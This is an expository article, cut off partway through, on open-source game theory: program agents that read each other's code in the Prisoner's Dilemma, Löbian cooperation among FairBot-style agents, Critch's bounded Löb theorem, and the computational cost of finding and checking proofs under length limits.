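# Whether agents could verify each other's reasoning under realistic compute limits

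## What would it mean for two programs to verify each other's reasoning?

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A program can be written to cooperate only if it can prove, as a theorem of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate too. The other program may also be searching for a proof, so the theorem has to cover that program's reasoning as well as its final move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace this setting to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and suggest that it can also model smart contracts and institutions with public rules.

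### The game and its equilibria

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
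| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting always raises a player's own payoff by one and lowers the other player's by two. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 2 if they both cooperated. The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about, such as their reputations.

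In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program receives the text of the other as input and returns C or D. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one, which makes it an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the larger game whose moves are programs.

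The definition only makes sense if the programs halt, since a program that runs forever produces no action and so no payoff. Tennenholtz guaranteed halting by using a small programming language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts players to a set of programs in which every program must return an action against every other.

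Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code, though other equilibria now exist too. DefectBot, which ignores its input and defects, is a best reply to itself, so two DefectBots form a program equilibrium with payoffs of 1 each.

### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program is called CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. (A program can obtain its own source code through a standard technique called quining.) Two CliqueBots match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

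Tennenholtz extended the construction to other games. Programs that compare texts and punish a mismatch can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach through their choice of actions, including random choices, as long as each player gets at least its floor. A player's floor is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is 1.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Its weakness is that it cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own exactly. In Critch's example, a copy of CliqueBot has an added comment, which the computer ignores. The copy's instructions are unchanged, but its text no longer matches the original's, so the two programs defect against each other and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 1. The same thing happens if one player writes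 the program in Python and the other writes it in C++.

A list of approved texts would help a little. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone has to work out in advance, outside the program, which opponents deserve cooperation. The program still has no way to deal with an opponent that isn't on the list.

### Why mutual simulation never finishes

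Testing what the opponent does seems better than examining how its author wrote it. A program could run the opponent's code with its own code as input and copy the resulting action. This works immediately against DefectBot.

Now let two such programs, A and B, meet. To choose an action, A runs B on A's code. That run of B begins by running A on B's code, which begins by running B again. Every run opens another run before it can return anything, so neither program ever produces an action. (Simulation can be made to halt, for instance by having each program cooperate outright with some small probability, as Cooper and colleagues discuss.)

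A proof is another way to learn what a program will do. CooperateBot, the program that ignores its input and cooperates, has one line of code. Anyone who reads that line can prove, without running it, that CooperateBot cooperates with every possible opponent. More generally, a proof about a program can be much shorter than a record of the program's run. Whether this also helps when the opponent is looking for proofs too depends on some facts about formal proof.

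### Formal proofs, and statements about them

A formal proof is a finite text in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so it can be checked mechanically, line by line. This literature usually uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences about whole numbers can describe how any computer program runs, so "program X returns C when it reads program Y" can be written as a sentence that PA may be able to prove.

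The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Critch counts symbols instead of lines because a three-line proof is of little use if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer. Even the proof of an obvious fact has a minimum length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that a proof that DefectBot defects can't fit in ten characters, but a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be ample in any reasonable proof language.

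The notations "PA ⊢ φ" and "□φ" are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA, made from the outside, that a proof of φ exists. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic stating that some number codes a proof of φ, which arithmetic can express because any text can be coded as a number. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that the difference matters because □φ can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. The bounded version □_k φ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

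A failed search is weaker evidence than it may look, because the absence of a proof of φ with at most k symbols does not imply that the negation of φ has one. Duclaux and colleagues list these among the statements that readers must not confuse. The arguments below also assume that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. LaVictoire's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post announcing the 2014 paper, credits the program to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called cousin_it. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and since PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate.

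This unlimited FairBot is a mathematical definition that no computer could run. When no proof exists, its search never ends, so it never reaches the instruction to defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of its opponent and defects if it is false. The runnable version, FairBot_k, searches only proofs of at most k symbols.

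Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The mutual dependence looks like the endless simulation again, and when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about the bounded version, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

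In words, Löb's theorem says that if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ. In symbols:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Anyone who trusts PA accepts □φ → φ for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for those φ that PA can already prove. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", a proof in PA of "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, and by Löb's theorem PA would then also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

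The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if ψ is provable, then φ". A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies a ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume that PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). Then:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ amounts to. PA also proves □ψ, because it can confirm that the proof of ψ exists. Put together, these give a proof of φ. PA can carry out this whole argument itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
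2. The assumption turns □φ into φ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
4. Now that ψ has a proof, PA ⊢ □ψ, and step 2 gives PA ⊢ φ.

A single finite sentence that refers to itself once replaces the infinite chain "A proves that B proves that A proves..."

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is even shorter. Their source code may differ. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

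1. Anyone can read off from the two programs that a proof of A makes the second cooperate and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. So PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. It follows that PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

So the proof that each FairBot needs does exist, and both cooperate. This is called Löbian cooperation. If there were a proof that both cooperate, they would cooperate, and by Löb's theorem that is enough for such a proof to exist. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

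The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate. FairBots that use different proof systems also cooperate, as long as both systems can prove everything in some shared theory that is strong enough for the argument.

The same reasoning does not deliver mutual defection, even though two FairBots that each defect for want of a proof would also seem to form a consistent picture. LaVictoire explains the asymmetry by what each program looks for. A proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other does, but defection follows only from the absence of a proof, and PA cannot prove that any given sentence lacks a proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA could prove that even one sentence is unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

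Neither player has a reason to switch away from FairBot. A player can get a payoff above 2 only by defecting while the other cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because almost anything that does not respond to predictions about its opponent can count as a CooperateBot. Their example, which they admit is facetious, is the common cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but does not, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

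Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The test against DefectBot screens out opponents that cooperate unconditionally. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

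PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only for lack of a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, but PA+1 does so by axiom and therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can confirm that this PA+1 proof exists. Since FairBot passes the DefectBot test, PrudentBot's choice against it depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and the earlier argument from Löb's theorem still applies. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason, but could not do so if it used plain PA for both tests.

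The table gives the payoff that each program on the left earns against various opponents.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy of itself | Copy of itself with a comment added | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes only that program's exact source code. Barasz and colleagues also mention TrollBot, which rewards only programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They acknowledge that their setup is artificial. It assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations.

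### Existence, finding and checking

The proof budget k makes an agent stop searching so that it can act. Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that two copies of FairBot_k still cooperate when k is large enough. To describe how much work this takes, we can use complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. Polynomial growth, which is no faster than some fixed power of that size, counts as efficient.

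The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* gives finding the shortest path between two addresses on a map as an example of an efficiently solvable task. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does φ have a proof of at most k symbols?" is in NP if the time allowed may grow with k itself, since the proof is the evidence. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers come with such evidence. For example, a proof of φ with at most k symbols shows that the answer to "Does φ have no proof of at most k symbols?" is "no". PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes P, NP and coNP.

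Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on November 28. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, states the question informally as whether everything that is efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. If it were, a short proof would never be much harder to find than to check.

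The agents that Critch and colleagues describe use separate functions to check proofs and to search for them. The checker takes a text and decides whether it is a proof of a given statement, which the paper assumes takes time proportional to the length of the text. The search function generates every possible text in alphabetical order and passes each to the checker, so the search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10^180 texts of exactly 100 symbols, and 100 symbols is very short for a formal proof. If the programmer arranges for the right proof to come up first, the proof and the checker stay the same, but both agents stop in a tiny fraction of a second and cooperate because they skip the search.

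So when two bounded agents meet, there are three things to ask, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others:

- Does a proof of at most k symbols exist? If not, no amount of computing speed will produce cooperation between agents that insist on one.
- Can an agent find the proof in the time it has? A proof may exist well within the budget and still be out of reach of any search the agent can afford.
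- Can an agent check the proof once it has the text? This is by far the cheapest of the three tasks, but somebody has to supply the text first.

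## Does proof-based cooperation survive a limit on proof length?

Nobody could run the unlimited FairBot, so its cooperation might be a side effect of infinite resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, reported that some readers of the 2014 results worried about this, and Critch did too. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch compares the situation to infinite sets. An infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself, which is impossible for a finite set. Similarly, perhaps only an infinite reasoner can reason about itself completely enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

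### Why the ordinary theorem is not enough

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". To apply Löb's theorem, PA has to prove □φ → φ, which means that if φ has a proof of any length, then φ is true. The source code supports only the weaker statement □_k φ → φ, where the proof has at most k symbols, because FairBot_k ignores longer proofs.

Löb's theorem becomes false if □ is replaced with □_k. Take k to be a million and let φ be "0 = 1". No text of at most a million symbols is a proof of 0 = 1, and PA can prove this by checking every case. So PA proves ¬□_k φ, and therefore □_k φ → φ. If Löb's theorem held in this form, PA would prove 0 = 1.

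The same kind of check works for any sentence and any fixed k. PA proves the sentence if it has a proof of at most k symbols, and otherwise proves that no such proof exists. In both cases, PA proves the implication "if this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, then the sentence holds." This applies to "FairBot_k defects" as well as to "FairBot_k cooperates", so for a single value of k, the implication gives no reason to expect cooperation over defection.

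However, there are two ways to prove □_k φ → φ. The exhaustive check is far longer than k symbols and must be redone for each new k. The argument from FairBot's source code takes a few lines and is the same whether k is a thousand or a trillion. The bounded theorem relies on this difference.

### What it costs to mention k

In a simpler match, against CooperateBot, FairBot_k defects if its budget k is too small for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot_k cooperates once k is large enough. A single proof of fixed length N establishes that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k for every k. Proving this for one particular k takes only a few more lines, which substitute that number for the variable.

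Those lines are short because writing a number k in binary takes only about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. That is about 20 symbols for a million and 30 for a billion. The whole proof therefore needs N symbols plus some constant times lg k, and k eventually exceeds this total as it grows, however large N is. If the system wrote k as a row of k strokes, the number alone would take up the whole length limit and the proof would never fit. This is why Critch (2016) considers only proof systems that can write k in O(lg k) symbols, meaning at most a constant multiple of lg k.

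FairBot_k's match against itself is harder to analyze than its match against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever anyone proves about it, while a copy of FairBot_k cooperates only if its own proof search succeeds.

### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

The theorem also needs a measure of how much it costs to verify a proof inside the proof system. Write S for the system, which is PA or an extension of it. If φ has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists by describing the text and checking it line by line. This second proof is longer than the first. Critch's proof expansion function, E(n), is an upper bound on its length. It has to satisfy two conditions:

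- **Bounded necessitation.** If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then □_n φ has a proof of at most E(n) symbols.
- **Bounded inner necessitation.** S itself can prove that this is so. In symbols, S ⊢ □_n φ → □_E(n) □_n φ.

Now let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable function that sets the length limit. Critch requires f(k) to grow faster than E(O(lg k)), so that for every constant c, f(k) is larger than E(c · lg k) once k is large enough. The parametric bounded Löb theorem is then:

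Suppose a proof system S proves that, for every k, if p[k] has a proof in S of length at most f(k), then p[k] is true. Then there is a number k̂ such that S proves that p[k] is true for every k > k̂.

The number k is the parameter in the theorem's name. The premise requires a single proof that covers every value of k, so the exhaustive check cannot establish it. For "0 = 1", S would have to prove that no proof of any length leads to 0 = 1. This would amount to proving its own consistency, which S cannot do.

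The condition on f has to hold for every constant c. Critch and colleagues restate the theorem for a linear E but require only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak. Suppose p[k] is the false statement "k ≠ k" and f(k) is half of lg k. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and this sentence contains the number k, so no proof of p[k] fits within f(k). S can verify that for all k at once. The theorem's premise is then trivially true, but its conclusion is false. Their applications are unaffected because they use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2, which exceed every multiple of lg k.

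In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected a result like this but that nobody had written up a satisfactory proof, which was grounds for suspicion. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied the lengths of proofs of consistency statements, but Critch could not simply cite that work because the agents' source code refers to the length of the proofs that others may write about them. Critch published the theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

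### The proof and its costs

The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also counts symbols. It uses a second length limit, g(k), for proofs of the self-referential sentence. g(k) has to grow faster than every multiple of lg k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The condition on f guarantees that such a g exists. For example, if f(k) = k and E is a polynomial, g(k) = (lg k)² works. Below, f and g are short for f(k) and g(k).

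1. **The diagonal sentence.** The diagonal lemma also works for sentences with a parameter. It supplies a ψ[k] for which S proves, for all k, that ψ[k] ↔ (□_g ψ[k] → p[k]). In words, ψ[k] amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k]". One proof covers every k, so the cost is a fixed number of symbols.

2. **Bounded necessitation.** Since S has proved this equivalence, S can also prove that the proof exists. It follows that for each k, the implication ψ[k] → (□_g ψ[k] → p[k]) has a proof of O(lg k) symbols. The only part of the cost that grows is the cost of writing k.

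3. **Distribution.** Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its premise, one can put the two together and add the conclusion as a last line. The lengths add up, with a little extra for the new line. Now suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g symbols and that □_g ψ[k] has a proof of at most b symbols. Distributing twice over the implication from step 2 gives a proof of p[k] with at most g + b + O(lg k) symbols.

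4. **Inner necessitation.** If ψ[k] has a proof of at most g symbols, then □_g ψ[k] has a proof of at most E(g) symbols, so b can be E(g). S has now shown that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k] has a proof of at most g + E(g) + O(lg k) symbols. The term E(g) is by far the most expensive part of the argument.

5. **The premise of the theorem.** Because of how g was chosen, this total is below f once k passes some number k₁. So p[k] has a proof of at most f symbols, and by the premise p[k] is true. S has therefore proved □_g ψ[k] → p[k] for all k > k₁. By step 1, this is the same as proving ψ[k].

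6. **The final step.** S proved ψ[k] for all k > k₁ in a single proof of fixed length, so the proof for one particular k needs only that length plus O(lg k) symbols. Since g grows faster than any multiple of lg k, this is less than g once k is large enough. S can verify this too, so S proves □_g ψ[k], and step 5 then gives p[k].

Step 6 requires g to be large enough for a proof of ψ[k], and step 5 requires f to be large enough for E(g). Because g only needs to grow logarithmically in k, it can be tiny compared with k. Even if E increases lengths enormously, it is applied to a very small number. If each mention of k took k symbols, g would already be larger than k, and the argument would fail when f(k) = k.

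Step 5 implicitly requires that S can prove the total proof length is below f(k) for large k, a condition Levine calls internal domination. This proof is routine when f(k) = k and the length is a polynomial in lg k. For an arbitrary computable f, the inequality could be true but unprovable in S.

### FairBot_k against itself

Let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k will find it and cooperate. This follows from the source code for all k at once, so S can prove the premise of the theorem. The theorem then gives a k̂ such that S proves p[k] for all k > k̂. Since S is sound, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever k > k̂.

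The Löbian proof that the agents find uses only one fact about the search, that it finds any proof of at most k symbols. The proof does not have to list the texts that each agent examined, and such a list would be far too long to fit in the budget.

FairBot_k is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as the unlimited FairBot. If the budget is too small, two copies defect against each other, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

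The programs don't have to be copies of each other. Suppose two different programs with the same budget each cooperate on finding a proof that the other does. We can let p[k] be the statement that both cooperate. Adding a few lines to a proof of p[k] turns it into a proof that one particular program cooperates. To leave room for those lines, Critch and colleagues set f(k) to k/2 in arguments of this kind. Since k/2 outgrows every constant multiple of lg k, the theorem still applies.

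The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD_k, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within budget k, that its opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, even though it looks like the more generous program. A short proof of defection would make both copies defect, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

The agents also don't need to be certain of what the other will do. In another variant, each agent looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For q of at least 0.5 and a large budget, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

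Even specialists can get these matches wrong. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID_k, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for a large enough budget, DIMCID_k defects against every program, including CooperateBot, which always cooperates. But Critch and colleagues state, as the answer to an exercise marked "easy", that DIMCID_k and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Their answer seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects, so one would expect no proof that anything implies its defection.

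DIMCID_k defects whatever its opponent does, because an implication with a false premise is true. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID_k defects. Then "DIMCID_k cooperates" is false, and a few more lines prove "if DIMCID_k cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID_k finds that proof and defects. A short proof of its defection would therefore make it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem it does. Critch's earlier post on IndignationBot, the same program under another name, already gave the correct answer.

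### Agents with different budgets

So far both agents have had the same budget k. Now suppose that FairBot_m meets FairBot_n, where n is vastly larger than m. To cooperate, FairBot_m has to prove a sentence about FairBot_n, and this sentence contains the number n. If m is a million and n has ten million binary digits and no shorter description, the sentence alone is too long for FairBot_m's budget. FairBot_m then defects, regardless of what FairBot_n would do.

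Critch's remedy is to let the budget grow with the length ℓ of the opponent's source code, so that the agent searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. More generally, an agent with parameter k is G-fair if S proves that the agent cooperates with any opponent of length ℓ whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates. A G-fair agent may also cooperate for other reasons, and it doesn't have to search for proofs.

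Critch's second theorem concerns any two families of G-fair agents, A and B. If G grows fast enough, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than r. The two agents may have different authors, code and budgets. Critch and colleagues describe the effect as rewarding "legible" cooperation, because an opponent must both cooperate and be written so that a bounded search can verify its cooperation. Tangled code might prevent that verification.

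G(ℓ) must be greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f is again a function that grows faster than E(O(lg k)). The exponential appears because a program of ℓ symbols can contain a number as large as about 2^ℓ, and the agents need room for proofs that include this number. A faster-growing f makes the condition more demanding, and E determines how slowly f can grow. The table shows how demanding the condition is for an opponent whose program has 1,000 symbols, using illustrative choices of f.

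| Proof expansion function E(n) | A permitted choice of f(k) | Extra budget needed, G(1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in n | k | More than 6 × 10^301 symbols |
| Linear in n | (lg k)² | More than 6 million symbols |
| Polynomial of degree 16 | (lg k)^17 | More than 6 × 10^51 symbols |

Critch describes this extra budget as "a small term" in the post on IndignationBot. That is fair for the second row, but in the third row the extra budget is far beyond anything a physical computer could store. The theorem's practical meaning therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes to verify a proof inside S.

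### How fast the proof expansion function grows

Critch expected E to be linear. Real proof checkers run in time proportional to the length of the proof, so a written record of the check should be longer than the original by only a constant factor. Critch and colleagues explicitly assumed this, but did not derive it for a particular proof system. They supposed that there is a constant e*, the "proof expansion constant", such that a proof of k symbols can be verified by another proof of at most e* · k symbols.

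Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a theorem. They chose a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D and an axiom about them, and formalized the bounded Löb theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In their version, if S proves that □_k p[k] → p[k] for all k above some number, then there is a threshold above which p[k] always has a proof of at most k symbols. This is the form of the conclusion that the agents need. It follows that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, and Lean has checked that too.

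Critch and colleagues listed four assumptions about the proof system. The first is that S can express every computable function, which holds because S extends PA. The second is that S can write k in O(lg k) symbols, which holds because the formalization uses binary numerals. The third is that proofs can introduce abbreviations, which Duclaux and colleagues did not need. The fourth is that the effort of verifying a proof grows linearly with its length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this with a polynomial bound, proving that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, then the statement that such a proof exists can itself be proved in a number of symbols that is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16.

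Bounded inner necessitation accounts for 96,000 of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines. Until that part was complete, the bounded Löb theorem and FairBot_k's cooperation with itself were both conditional on it.

A polynomial E of degree 16 grows slowly enough for the theorem, even though doubling n makes n^16 65,536 times as large. Step 4 applies E only to g(k), which can be as small as a power of lg k. Raising that to the 16th power gives a higher power of lg k, which k eventually overtakes. A polynomial of any other degree would also work, for the same reason. An exponential E would grow too fast. If E(n) were 2^n, then E(c · lg k) would be k^c, which is larger than k whenever c is greater than 1.

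The degree of 16 is an upper bound for one system and one way of measuring length, and the true degree may be much lower. The system has no abbreviations, and the length measure counts every formula in play at each step of a proof. S also has to represent texts indirectly, by coding them as numbers and describing the codes with addition and multiplication. A proof system designed for reasoning about programs might come closer to Critch's linear estimate, though nobody has proved that one does.

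### How large the cooperation threshold is

The theorem guarantees cooperation above some threshold without giving its size. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, suspected that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but they are also true of non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. An agent that reasons in PA can't tell which model it is reasoning about. If the threshold were one of the extra numbers, no program anyone could run would reach it.

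This objection is wrong about the threshold, which is an ordinary natural number. The theorem is a statement about S made from outside S, and its proof finds k̂ by comparing how fast ordinary functions grow on ordinary numbers. The threshold in the Lean version is also an ordinary natural number. Even if PA proved only that some threshold exists, some ordinary number would have to be one, because PA is sound. FairBot_k's search doesn't depend on a choice of model either, since checking whether a text of at most k symbols is a proof is a finite task. But Stevens's practical concern remains, because an ordinary number can still be too large to be useful.

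We can get a rough sense of the possible sizes by assuming that the argument needs a certain number of symbols and checking when that number is at most k. The symbol counts in this table are made up for illustration and don't come from any actual proof system.

| Symbols the argument is assumed to need | Fits within k once k is about |
|---|---|
| 1,000 · lg k | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 · lg k | 25 million |
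| (lg k)^16 | 2^108, or 3 × 10^32 |
| (lg k)^32 | 2^256, or 10^77 |
| (1,000 · lg k)^16 | 2^290, or 2 × 10^87 |

In the first row, lg 14,000 is about 13.8, so the argument needs about 13,800 symbols and just fits. In the linear cases, multiplying the constant by a thousand multiplies the threshold by a little under two thousand. The fourth row follows from a degree of 16 if g(k) is (lg k)², the choice suggested earlier. So the guarantee could begin at a budget that an ordinary computer can store if the cost of verification is linear, but it might begin only at budgets that no computer will ever have if the cost is of degree 16.

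These figures show the point at which the general argument guarantees cooperation. The argument allows for the worst case at each step and has to work for every statement p[k] that meets the premise, so two particular FairBots may have a much shorter proof and cooperate at much smaller budgets. The only easy lower bound is that a proof can't be shorter than the sentence it proves, which has to identify both programs. The true threshold could lie anywhere in between. Below the guaranteed threshold, the agents may also cooperate at some budgets and defect at slightly larger ones, because each budget gives a different program and a different sentence to prove.

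Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists, but no one has published its value for any pair of FairBots. Levine lists the calculation as an open problem, starting with a more general question: given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of φ be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The degree-16 result deals with the most demanding step of such a bound, but the constants are still missing.

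Levine also suggests an experiment that needs no general theory. One could pick a weak proof system and two specific agents, run the bounded search, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this with longer agents would show whether this k grows polynomially with the length of their code.

If a short proof exists, FairBot_k uses only part of a large budget, because it tries shorter texts before longer ones and stops at the first proof it finds. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so FairBot_k has to go through every text of up to k symbols before it defects.

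## How hard is finding the proof in the worst case?

A literal FairBot_k searches by trying every text in turn, and the lowest illustrative threshold above was a budget of about 14,000 symbols. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2^14,000 texts of that length, or about 10^4214. A computer that had checked 10^18 texts per second since the Big Bang would by now have finished the texts of up to about 117 symbols. Each further symbol doubles the work, so a million such computers would extend that limit by only about 20 symbols.

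A search could skip the nonsense by starting from the axioms and writing only lines that follow from earlier ones, but it would still be too slow. If a proof has 200 lines and there are ten candidates for each line, there are still 10^200 sequences to search. Duclaux and colleagues call the search finite but "computationally impractical", so they prove what their programs would do instead of running them. An agent in an actual match would have to find the proof itself, so it matters whether some cleverer method always finds a short proof quickly when one exists.

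### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Kurt Gödel raised this question in a letter to von Neumann in 1956, before anyone had defined P or NP. Buss (2021) goes through the letter part by part in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Gödel observed that it is easy to build a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of n symbols in first-order logic, the logic that PA uses. He then asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n when the best machine is given the hardest formulas.

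Gödel thought it quite possible that the number of steps needed to find a proof of n symbols grows only in proportion to n or n². For a proof of 14,000 binary symbols, trial and error takes about 2^14,000 steps, while 14,000² is 196 million, which a laptop can do in about a second. Gödel wrote that a machine that fast could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms, and that if it found no proof for some very large n, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

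Gödel also stated, without proof, that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. Buss (1995) proved this in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. Buss supposes that a machine M answers correctly within a small fraction of n steps, and constructs a formula F that amounts to "M does not accept F within that many steps".

- If M accepts F, then F is false. But M accepts only formulas that have proofs, so F would be both false and provable.
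- If M does not accept F, then F is true. A proof of F only has to write out M's short run, which fits in n symbols. So F has a proof, and M was wrong not to accept it.

This minimum is far too low to show that search is hard, since even reading a proof of n symbols takes about n steps. Buss doubts Gödel's optimism because mathematics is hard for people and machines alike, and some of its hard questions amount to asking whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. His argument rests on experience, and nobody has proved it.

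### Bounded provability is NP-complete

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Buss proved that deciding whether a formula F has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables and connectives such as "and" and "not". Here k is written in unary, as a row of k strokes, so that the time allowed can grow with k.

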